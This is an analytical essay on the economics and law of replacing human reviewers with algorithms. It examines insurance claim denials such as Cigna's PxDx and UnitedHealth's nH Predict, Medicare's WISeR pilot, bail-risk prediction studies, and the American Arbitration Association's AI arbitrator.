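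In other respects, a shortage of readers pushes less strongly towards automation than competition does. A lender that keeps expensive underwriters loses business to lenders that don't, whereas a screening programme that keeps double reading gets longer queues and tired staff but retains its funding and patients. Somebody therefore has to decide to change, and that person will want evidence that withstands public scrutiny. This is why finance automated underwriting firm by firm with little published proof, while the MASAI trial took nearly five years from its first patient to its final results and the British authorities then began another trial.

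A shortage of radiologists can also end, if governments train more of them or AI reduces their other work enough that hospitals have readers to spare. Competition between lenders does not fade in this way, because when one lender cuts its costs, the others have more reason to cut theirs.

Where American imaging companies compete for patients, they have tended to add AI to human review. RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres, has charged women about $40 for an AI analysis on top of the radiologist's reading. Women paying for reassurance want more checks, and the law prevents competitors from testing demand for a cheaper mammogram with no radiologist.

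The second reader will therefore probably disappear from most low-risk mammograms in countries that are short of radiologists, in some of them well before EDITH reports on interval cancers. Denmark's largest programme has already made the change, on less evidence than now exists. The first reader's role is much safer, because the law, patients and the profession all favour keeping it, and the shortage alone has not overridden them. The more likely danger is that first readers will have to review more and more mammograms that software has already called normal, with less and less time for each.

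## Health insurance: medical review of coverage denials

American health insurers pay only for care they consider *medically necessary*, meaning roughly that it suits the patient's condition and meets accepted medical standards. Under *prior authorisation*, a doctor asks for the insurer's approval before treating the patient. Otherwise the doctor treats the patient first and sends the insurer a bill, called a claim, which the insurer pays or denies. A patient can appeal against a denial, first to the insurer and then, in most plans, to an independent reviewer. Insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to review denials made on medical grounds.

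Health insurers, like car lenders, compete with each other and know exactly how much they have paid out. But a lender loses money when an underwriter misjudges a borrower, whereas an insurer that wrongly denies a claim saves money unless the patient appeals and wins. The patient pays the bill or goes without the care. In the inequality c + a > l + h, a is the value of accuracy to the organisation. Accuracy benefits the insurer only when it prevents payments the insurer does not owe, and a reviewer who catches wrongful denials makes the insurer worse off.

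Patients can rarely respond to a wrongly denied claim by switching insurers. More than 150 million Americans are insured through their own or a relative's employer. The employer chooses the insurer, often offers only one or two plans, and usually lets workers switch once a year. A worker who buys insurance elsewhere gives up the employer's contribution, which is normally most of the premium. Employers can change insurers more easily, but many large ones are *self-funded*, meaning they pay claims themselves and hire an insurer to process them. A self-funded employer saves money on each denied claim, although it has to deal with angry staff. Insurers therefore compete mainly for customers who want low costs, and a patient with a wrongly denied claim has little influence on that competition.

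### Batches of denials at Cigna

In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers. The system compares each claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for particular illnesses and flags any mismatch. A medical director then signs the denials in batches. Former Cigna doctors said they signed them without opening patients' files. According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

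One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Reviewing them at five minutes each would have taken about five years of full-time work. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases each had handled.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not prevent anyone from receiving care. The last point is fair, although a patient left with one unexpected bill may avoid the next test.

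One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test. The patient, himself a physician, had bone pain, and the test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

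PxDx was more than a decade old by then and did not need modern AI. Many states already required a doctor to review denials made on medical grounds. A former executive who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that it might fall into a legal grey zone, although Cigna's lawyers had approved it. If the former employees' account is right, Cigna was meeting the review requirement with reviews that were only nominal.

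Cigna members in California sued the company in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they argued that it broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. The case was still in progress in September 2026.

### The price of reading the file

Nominal review is tempting because it saves time and money. Suppose a medical director costs $150 an hour and needs five minutes to read a file. Each review then costs $12.50, so 300,000 reviews would cost $3.75 million and take 25,000 hours, or two months' work for more than 70 full-time doctors. At 1.2 seconds each, the same 300,000 denials would take 100 hours.

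| Type of review | Cost per denial | Cost of 300,000 denials |
|---|---|---|
| Signature after 1.2 seconds | $0.05 | $15,000 |
| Five minutes of a doctor's time | $12.50 | $3.75 million |
| Full processing at an assumed $200 | $200 | $60 million |

The last row is closer to what former insurance executives told ProPublica. They said processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars, because staff enter the claim and a nurse screens it before a doctor reviews it. PxDx mostly covered tests and procedures that cost about that much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them than to review the claims.

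A 2014 Cigna presentation gives figures for a test of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating. Cigna expected that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. A five-minute review of each case would have cost much less than that. If each review had cost $200, Cigna would have lost over $1 million a year compared with paying every claim. Quick signatures therefore cut the cost of existing denials and also made it profitable to deny claims that Cigna used to pay.

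Careful review might cost an insurer more in additional claims paid than in doctors' time. Suppose one in ten of the 300,000 denials was wrong and the average claim was $200. Careful reviewers would find 30,000 wrongful denials, and the insurer would pay another $6 million. If it relied on appeals instead, and 5% of those patients appealed and won, it would pay $300,000. Federal law limits this gain on policies where the insurer bears the risk, because it must spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and improving its quality. That limit does not apply to self-funded employers.

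### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known court case about automated denials concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to predict how many days of care the patient will need, for example in a nursing home after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth used it in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare's benefits.

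The families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry, summarises the complaint in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). The complaint alleges that, because of the algorithm, UnitedHealth stopped paying for the rehabilitation of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, after about 19 days. It also alleges that about 90% of such denials were reversed on appeal, although only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

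The complaint's 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, though news reports often present it as the program's error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, the complaint's figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, leaving 99,800 denials that nobody re-examined. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the denials that weren't appealed could be much lower, but nobody can calculate it from appeals alone.

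Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents, first reported by the health news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that account is right, staff had a strong reason to agree with the program no matter how much time they had to read the file.

The company denies that the program makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, says in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that staff use the program as a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

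The court has ruled only on narrower questions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) recounts that the judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed breach-of-contract claims to proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about how the program works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code. She left open whether UnitedHealth used the program to decide coverage.

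Her order also cites a 2024 report by the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The finding does not show that the program caused the increase or that the extra denials were wrong. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, shows that the two sides still disputed UnitedHealth's defences and whether members could recover part of their premiums.

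### How a doctor's review became law

California passed Senate Bill 1120 in 2024, after the reports about PxDx and nH Predict. Under the law, since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary. Insurers may use AI in their reviews, but it must use the patient's own medical history and not rely only on data about groups of patients. The AI may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. According to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, Washington, Texas and Arizona also prohibit denials by AI alone.

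These state laws do not apply to self-funded employer plans, because federal law prevents states from regulating them. Such plans cover well over half of workers with insurance through their jobs. Federal rules for these plans require the insurer to consult a health professional when a patient appeals against a medical judgement, but do not require a doctor to make the first denial. Human review of a first denial may therefore still be voluntary for tens of millions of people, unless the employer's contract requires it.

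Federal rules specific to Medicare Advantage require insurers to have a physician or another suitable professional review denials made on medical grounds, and since 2024 that person must have expertise relevant to the care requested. In guidance issued that year, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said an algorithm may assist with a decision but the insurer must base it on the individual patient's circumstances.

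In June 2025 about 50 insurers pledged to reform prior authorisation. They promised that medical professionals would continue to review all denials made on clinical grounds, but they described this as existing practice, so the promise committed them to little new. They also promised to approve most electronic requests instantly by 2027. Insurers will therefore automate approvals, which few patients object to, and keep a person's signature on denials.

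### Who decides in Medicare's pilot

CMS adopted the same division of labour in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Yaver (2026) notes in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that CMS announced the pilot within days of the insurers' pledge. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had seldom required prior authorisation. Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have had to either request it for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, or have CMS's contractors review the claim before Medicare pays.

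Private technology companies process the requests. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is for software to approve as many as possible automatically, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The clinician can therefore overturn the software's refusals but may never see its approvals. This protects patients if the clinician is free to disagree with the software.

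The companies, however, receive a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A company loses this payment if the refusal is later overturned, it covers the cost of handling repeat requests, and CMS audits its accuracy. CMS argues that these rules discourage wrongful refusals. But the digital-rights group EFF, which sued CMS for records of the pilot, found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%.

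The threat of reversal may also be weak if few refusals are challenged. Potter reports that in Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. At those rates, a WISeR company would lose its payment on only about one refusal in ten. However, doctors can resubmit a WISeR request as often as they like, and they seem to do so much more readily than people appeal Medicare Advantage denials. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites a report that in Texas the approval rate was about 62% on first submission and 84% after physicians at the contractor, Cohere Health, had reviewed requests. If both figures describe the same requests, more than half of those not approved at first were approved later.

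This is the best sign in these insurance cases that human review changes results. It does not show how often a physician disagreed with the software, because some doctors may only have added a missing document. Members of Congress asked CMS for a figure that would help, the number of refusals overturned after the patient's doctor discussed the case with a reviewer (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

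The pilot has gone worse elsewhere. EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, which handles Washington state, refused more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes a letter in which CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter in early February, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, and did not propose to have clinicians review the requests in the meantime.

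Hanson also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. CMS still sets the coverage criteria, and patients can still appeal to Medicare. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot.

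### Fewer treatments, but which ones?

The pilot has reduced use of the services it targets. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports a comparison of the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that the data include patients who are not on Medicare, so the fall among those subject to the pilot was probably larger. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, so a general decline in treatment is an unlikely explanation.

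Hannah Neprash, who led the study, says it cannot yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also cannot separate the effects of the AI, the clinicians' review and the paperwork, since the comparison states had none of them. Paperwork alone can deter people. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent 10 hours on the road to get one injection because his clinic did not have approval the first time. When the clinic asked him to make another trip to fill out a form, he did not go. When a patient gives up like this, Medicare spends less even though no reviewer has judged the case.

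There is less evidence on whether the rules about reviewers changed denials, and the Medicare Advantage figures are not encouraging. Insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests in 2023, or about 6.4%. In 2024, the first year in which a reviewer needed relevant expertise, the health research organisation KFF put the denial rate at about 7.7%, and patients still won about four appeals in five. The rule may still have helped, because the mix of insurers and requests also changed and denials might have risen further without it. But if it had made reviewers much more careful, either the number of denials or the share reversed on appeal should have fallen, and neither did noticeably.

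Insurers in federal programmes must also publish their prior-authorisation figures every year, starting in March 2026. Researchers will be able to track each insurer's approvals and reversals. But the first reports came out after the reviewer rules took effect, so they provide no baseline for judging those rules.

### What a signature is worth

Cigna's doctors signed every PxDx denial, so requiring a signature would not have stopped the system. The newer laws also require the reviewer to consider the individual patient. Regulators will find that hard to enforce from the decision alone, because a denial letter looks the same whether or not the doctor read the file.

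A signature has some value because it gives patients and courts someone to hold accountable. The claims against UnitedHealth survived because the company had promised that people would decide. If it had told members that software would decide, the families would have had a weaker contract claim. Mandated review can therefore raise the legal cost, l, of letting a machine decide, even where it does little to improve accuracy. Insurers also have a reason to keep the signature, since it lets them tell patients and courts that a doctor made the decision.

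Regulators have better ways to find out whether reviewers are exercising judgement. Insurers' systems already record how many cases each doctor closes, and a regulator could ask for those records. It could also pay independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. At $200 a case, a sample of 1,000 would cost $200,000. If about 10% of denials were wrong, a sample of that size would measure the error rate to within about two percentage points. Doctors would disagree about some cases, as they did over the vitamin D test, so the regulator would need several opinions on the hardest ones. To change insurers' behaviour, the regulator would have to fine them more for wrongful denials than they save by making them.

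Without such checks, insurers will probably keep their medical directors and give each of them more denials to sign. Language models will also make nominal review harder to recognise, because they can read an entire medical record and draft a detailed, personal explanation for the doctor to approve. Some patients may be better off, since software that reads the whole file could easily be fairer than a doctor who does not open it. But the insurer, which saves money on wrongful denials, would choose and adjust that software, and a doctor with a few seconds per case could not tell whether it had been set to deny too many claims.

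## Bail and arbitration: why judges stay when algorithms predict better

Health insurers automated denials because it saved them money, without first having to show that software judged medical need better than doctors. In psychology, experts have rarely been replaced despite strong evidence for replacing them. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts' forecasts and a formula's, on questions such as which students would do well and which parolees would reoffend. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the expert in 6% to 16%. Experts did relatively badly when they had interviewed the person they were judging,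 although the interview is the usual argument for asking an expert.

Meehl wrote in 1986 that his findings had changed clinical practice very little. Clinics that made poor forecasts did not lose patients to clinics that made good ones, because patients could not compare them. Lenders also had formulas that beat their experts, but a lender that adopted one could take its rivals' best customers. Evidence that a machine decides better shows only that somebody could gain by replacing people, and whether they are replaced depends on who would collect that gain.

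Much of the evidence comparing human and machine decisions comes from criminal courts, which face almost no pressure to give up human review. Private arbitrators, whom the two sides of a dispute agree to use and pay for, face more pressure, but much less is known about how well they or machines decide.

### The forecast behind a bail decision

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, often in a hearing that lasts a few minutes. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug treatment, or set money bail, a deposit the defendant loses by not coming back. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. The decision depends largely on a forecast of whether a released defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime. Researchers call either outcome misconduct.

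Bail decisions seem well suited to software because American judges make millions of them a year and misconduct usually shows up within months. But a court learns about misconduct only for the people it released. This is the *selective labels* problem, which lenders also have with declined applicants.

A simple comparison between judge and algorithm is misleading because judges can see things that the case file leaves out. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but one of them threatens a witness in the courtroom. The judge jails that one and releases the other, who causes no trouble. An algorithm trained on the released defendant's outcome will rate people with this record as safe. The judge will then appear to have jailed a harmless person, because the threat isn't in the file.

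### Using lenient judges to check strict ones

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues got around part of this problem by using records from New York City, where judges differ in how many people they release but court schedules give them similar mixes of defendants.

1. A lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 108 miss court.
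2. The strict judge has therefore jailed 100 more people and prevented 27 missed appearances.
3. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and picks the 100 riskiest to jail instead.
4. Since all 900 went free, the court's records show what those 100 did. If 45 of them missed court, the algorithm would have prevented 45 missed appearances for the same number of people in jail.

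None of these steps requires guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In the real data, the strict judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest. The algorithm could have matched their reduction in missed appearances by jailing roughly half as many additional people.

The method can't test what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jail. For the study's best-known results, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore had to estimate those outcomes from similar defendants who went free. In that simulation, the algorithm cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances. New York's judges jailed about 260 of every 1,000 defendants, and about 110 of those they released missed court. The algorithm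 could have reduced the number who missed court to about 83, or the number jailed to about 150. These are upper limits, but even half the gain would be large for a change that needs no new jails or police.

The city got a new algorithm, which advises judges but does not replace them. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), two of the researchers from the New York study, acknowledge support for building it from the Criminal Justice Agency, the non-profit that assesses the city's defendants.

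### When judges override the score

Algorithmic advice helps only if people can tell when to ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests whether judges can do this, using a large mid-Atlantic city where judges already saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and often overrode the recommendation.

They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse merely for being more lenient. They again used the differences between judges to estimate misconduct among people whom the algorithm would have released but a judge had jailed. Among defendants below a given score, some judges release more than others, and misconduct changes as the share released rises. They extended that trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone below the score. The result depends on the trend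 continuing past the most lenient real judge, though several other ways of extending it gave similar answers.

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing whom to override at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked alike on file, so the difference lay in how they used information outside the file. Angelova and colleagues tested this by modeling each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The good judges did better than the model of their decisions, which means that what they learned in court helped, while the bad judges did worse than theirs. The bad judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after a different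 defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the good judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

A court could identify its best judges and let only them override the algorithm, much as the Chinese lender learned which loan officers added something. It would need each judge's record to do this, because the skilled judges and the others had similar experience, politics and demographics, although the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. By the sample-size formula, telling a misconduct rate of 16% from one of 13.6% takes about 3,400 released defendants in each group. A busy judge might release that many defendants in a few years, so measurement is difficult here but not the main obstacle.

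Other evidence is less favorable to algorithms. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Ashesh Rambachan's 2024 estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes. That is far below 90%, but the two figures measure different things. Rambachan's is a minimum, because he counts a judge only if no reasonable set of priorities could explain the pattern of decisions. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, also call the forecast "enormously difficult for all people", which suggests that recruiting better judges would not solve the problem.

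In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers showed the judge an algorithm's risk assessment in a random half of about 1,900 cases. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2025 that the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following it alone would have been worse than letting the judge decide unaided. A language model far weaker than current ones also did worse than the judge. The Wisconsin tool adds up points for nine facts about the defendant and is much cruder than the New York algorithm. So whether algorithms predict better than judges depends on which algorithm a court uses, and many American courts use simple ones. A current language model that read the whole file would probably forecast better than either a judge or a simple tool, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

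### Kentucky's return to old habits

From 2011, a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that such releases rose sharply at first, then fell back over the next few years as judges returned to their old practice. Missed appearances and new arrests did not fall.

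A judge had little to lose by drifting back. Judges don't lose customers when they jail a harmless person, and the mistake never appears in the records, because a jailed defendant has no chance to prove the judge wrong. But if a released defendant kills someone, it will be in the news, and many American judges have to win elections. A recommendation can reduce the fear of being blamed for a release. Alex Albright, who studied the same reform, found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases, plausibly because it gave them something to point to if the case went badly. In the inequality c + a > l + h, an algorithm can therefore lower a judge's personal share of l even while the judge still makes the decision.

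Kentucky's courts did not compete for defendants. A prosecutor or defence lawyer may sometimes manoeuvre for a particular judge, but a defendant cannot move a case to a county with better forecasts. Taxpayers, who would save on jails, can influence judges' methods only by voting. In 2020, about 56% of California voters rejected a law to replace money bail with risk assessments. The bail-bond industry had paid for much of the opposition, but some civil-rights groups also opposed the law because they expected the assessments to repeat the racial bias in arrest records.

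### What the forecast leaves undecided

Even if an algorithm estimated risk perfectly, someone would still have to decide how harmful detention is compared with misconduct. If a court counts the harm of detention as D and the harm of misconduct as H, it should detain a defendant only when the chance of misconduct is above D/H. A court that considers detention a fifth as bad as misconduct has a threshold of 20%, so it will jail a defendant with a 30% risk. If it considers detention half as bad, the threshold is 50% and the same defendant goes home.

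Because the New York and mid-Atlantic studies kept the release rate fixed, they can show that the judges often jailed the wrong people, but not whether the judges jailed too many. In a survey that Stevenson and Sandra Mayson published in 2022, people typically considered a day in jail about as bad as being burgled. If legislators based policy on that comparison, very few defendants would be risky enough to jail, and ranking them more accurately would matter less.

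New York's legislators moved some way in that direction. From January 2020, most people arrested for non-violent offences were released without bail, whatever their predicted risk. Yale Scientific quotes the researcher Julia Dressel as arguing that nobody should lose their liberty because of risk before a fair trial, and cites an estimate that the reform could reduce the number of people in pretrial detention by 43%. That is close to the simulated 41.9% from better prediction, but without any assurance that missed appearances would stay level. Legislators later gave judges back some of their discretion. In the cases still covered by the new rule, release did not depend on a prediction by either a judge or an algorithm.

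Defendants are also owed reasons for a decision and a chance to dispute them before a higher court. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis partly on the basis of a risk score, and he objected that the score's maker kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled that judges may consult such a score but may not let it determine the sentence. A public points scale would solve the secrecy problem, because anyone can look up how it works. A language model can write pages of reasons, but reasons written afterwards may not describe how it reached the result, which a defendant needs to know to challenge it on appeal.

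The law mostly requires humans to make the decisions in criminal courts. The EU's AI Act treats AI that helps judges apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble adds that a human must make the final decision. Judges could still approve an algorithm's score without really reviewing it, but so far the evidence from bail suggests the opposite problem, that they depart from the score too often.

### Would people accept a machine judge?

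Lawyers often argue that having a day in court means appearing before a human judge. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested this idea in two experiments published in 2022, asking American adults to read about legal proceedings and rate their fairness. Participants thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand, and participants rated an AI judge that did both about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

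Participants rated the AI lower mainly because they doubted its accuracy and thoroughness, and less because they thought it would not hear or understand the person in front of it. Part of the apparent demand for legitimacy may therefore be a belief about accuracy, which could change as people see more of what AI can do. But the participants had nothing at stake, and someone facing jail may care more about who decides the case. In a 2025 study by Anna Fine, Emily Berthelot and Shawn Marsh, people judging bail and sentencing scenarios also had more confidence in judges who relied on their own expertise than in those who relied on AI.

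People may also disagree about what a better judge would do. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges responded to sympathy and largely disregarded precedent. Lawyers would disagree about which judged better, depending on whether they value predictability or mercy, and no later event, like a borrower's default, will show who is right.

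### A forum that both sides choose

In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private person decide their dispute, usually through a clause in a contract they signed long before. Courts enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award, much like a judgment. The proceedings are confidential. The parties pay for the service and, unlike the parties in a criminal case, can choose among competing providers.

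The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit founded in 1926, is one of the largest providers of arbitration. On 3 November 2025 it launched what it calls an AI arbitrator (AAA-ICDR, 2025). At first the service took only two-party construction disputes that both sides agreed to have decided from documents, without witnesses. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes it as the first tool from a major arbitration institution that generates awards, and reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 past awards. The service has since opened to commercial cases. As of July 2026, it handled only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California, according to the association's *Release Notes*.

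In the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* service, the two sides upload their arguments and evidence. The software summarises them, and each side can correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite before signing. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision". But the association says on the service's web page that the tool does not make case decisions on its own and that a human always decides.

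Both descriptions can be true if the arbitrator thinks the case through again. The parties cannot check this, because they never see the AI's draft or its analysis of the issues. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Under the rules, the AI also picks the arbitrator from the association's roster, although either side can object to the choice. The July update fixed a fault that had let arbitrators move on to setting the amount of money before completing the required review of the key issues.

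The association could settle much of this doubt. Its platform handles both the draft and the final award, so it could publish how often arbitrators change the draft's winner or amount. It could also have a second arbitrator decide a random sample of cases without seeing the draft, as a regulator could do with insurers' denials. If the second arbitrator reached a different result far more often than the first one changed the draft, that would suggest arbitrators were following the machine.

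### What the human costs

Filing a claim or counterclaim costs $2,500, which covers the association's administration and the arbitrator's pay. The rules do not specify the split, but IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, lists the flat rates the association paid human arbitrators in its quickest procedures in 2024. They were $1,750 for construction cases and $1,350 or $1,450 for commercial ones. If an arbitrator who reviews a draft earned the full construction rate, removing the human would save up to 70% of the fee. The actual saving is probably smaller, because checking a draft should take less time than writing an award.

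Removing the arbitrator would shorten a case by a week at most. The respondent has 10 business days to answer a claim. The claimant then has 10 to submit evidence, the respondent 10 to submit theirs, and the claimant another 10 to reply. If both sides use all their time, the case takes at least 45 business days, or nine weeks, including five for the arbitrator's award. The parties and their lawyers cause most of the wait, whereas in software the reviewers often do.

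The American Arbitration Association advertises cases that are 20% to 25% faster and 35% to 45% cheaper. Its web page now calls similar figures early results, but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures from early testing in October 2025, before the service had opened. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a larger reduction, from 60 to 75 days to 30 to 45 days. The law firm Akin's *International Arbitration* identifies this reduction as the association's projection. Parties could meet the projected time only by filing well before their deadlines.

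Few parties seem to have wanted the AI arbitrator in its first months. It had issued no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. That agreement is hard to get once a dispute has begun. A contractor waiting for payment wants a quick decision, but the customer who owes the money may prefer a slow one, and if the customer refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. In finance, exit needed only one person's choice, because an investor could send an order to a cheaper exchange without asking the seller on the other side.

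### Services with no human arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced its Resolution Simulator in March. The tool, which is already on sale, gives one party an AI-generated decision based on that party's own submissions, and no arbitrator reviews it. The decision is not binding, but it could still reduce the work of human arbitrators, because a company may settle if it sees that it would probably lose.

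Fortuna Arbitration, an American start-up, has promoted a service called Arbitrus, in which software decides the case. Courts may not enforce its decisions. American federal arbitration law dates from 1925 and does not clearly define an arbitrator. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement is questionable if no human signs the award. French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person.

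The risk that a court will refuse to enforce a machine-only award explains why human arbitrators remain for now. Suppose such an award saves the parties $1,750 in a $50,000 dispute, and the winner would lose the whole sum if a court refused to enforce it. A 3.5% chance of refusal then cancels the saving ($1,750 divided by $50,000). For a $10,000 dispute with the same saving, the break-even chance is 17.5%, so parties to small disputes can accept much more legal uncertainty.

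Courts have begun to hear cases about arbitrators' undisclosed use of AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a video-game customer accused an arbitrator of having ChatGPT decide the dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the use of AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award for overreliance on AI, leaving lawyers asking how much reliance is too much and how anyone would detect it. In January 2026, California's Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI and sent it to the state Assembly. Such a law would make voluntary review mandatory but, like the rules for insurers, could leave the review nominal.

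Companies that control the money can enforce their own decisions. By a widely quoted estimate, eBay's system has handled about 60 million disputes a year between buyers and sellers, about 90% of them without staff. In most of these, the software helped people reach an agreement rather than deciding the case itself. But when eBay does decide for a buyer, it can refund the payment without a court. Online marketplaces and payment firms can therefore stop using human decision-makers more easily than arbitrators can. For a $30 purchase, a human decision would often cost more than the goods.

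### Does choosing the forum bring in finance's pressure?

AI arbitration could spread mainly through contracts. When two companies sign a building contract, neither knows who will later want to delay, so both have reason to prefer a cheap and quick procedure. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) discusses how contract clauses could spread AI arbitration or rule it out. If clauses requiring it became standard, parties to new disputes would lose the veto that has kept use of the service low. The American Arbitration Association has commercial reasons to encourage such clauses. AAA-ICDR's February presentation, *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), describes better speed and access as a way of attracting new users. Its competitor JAMS had so far offered only AI transcription, so the association was not yet defending its business against a cheaper automated service.

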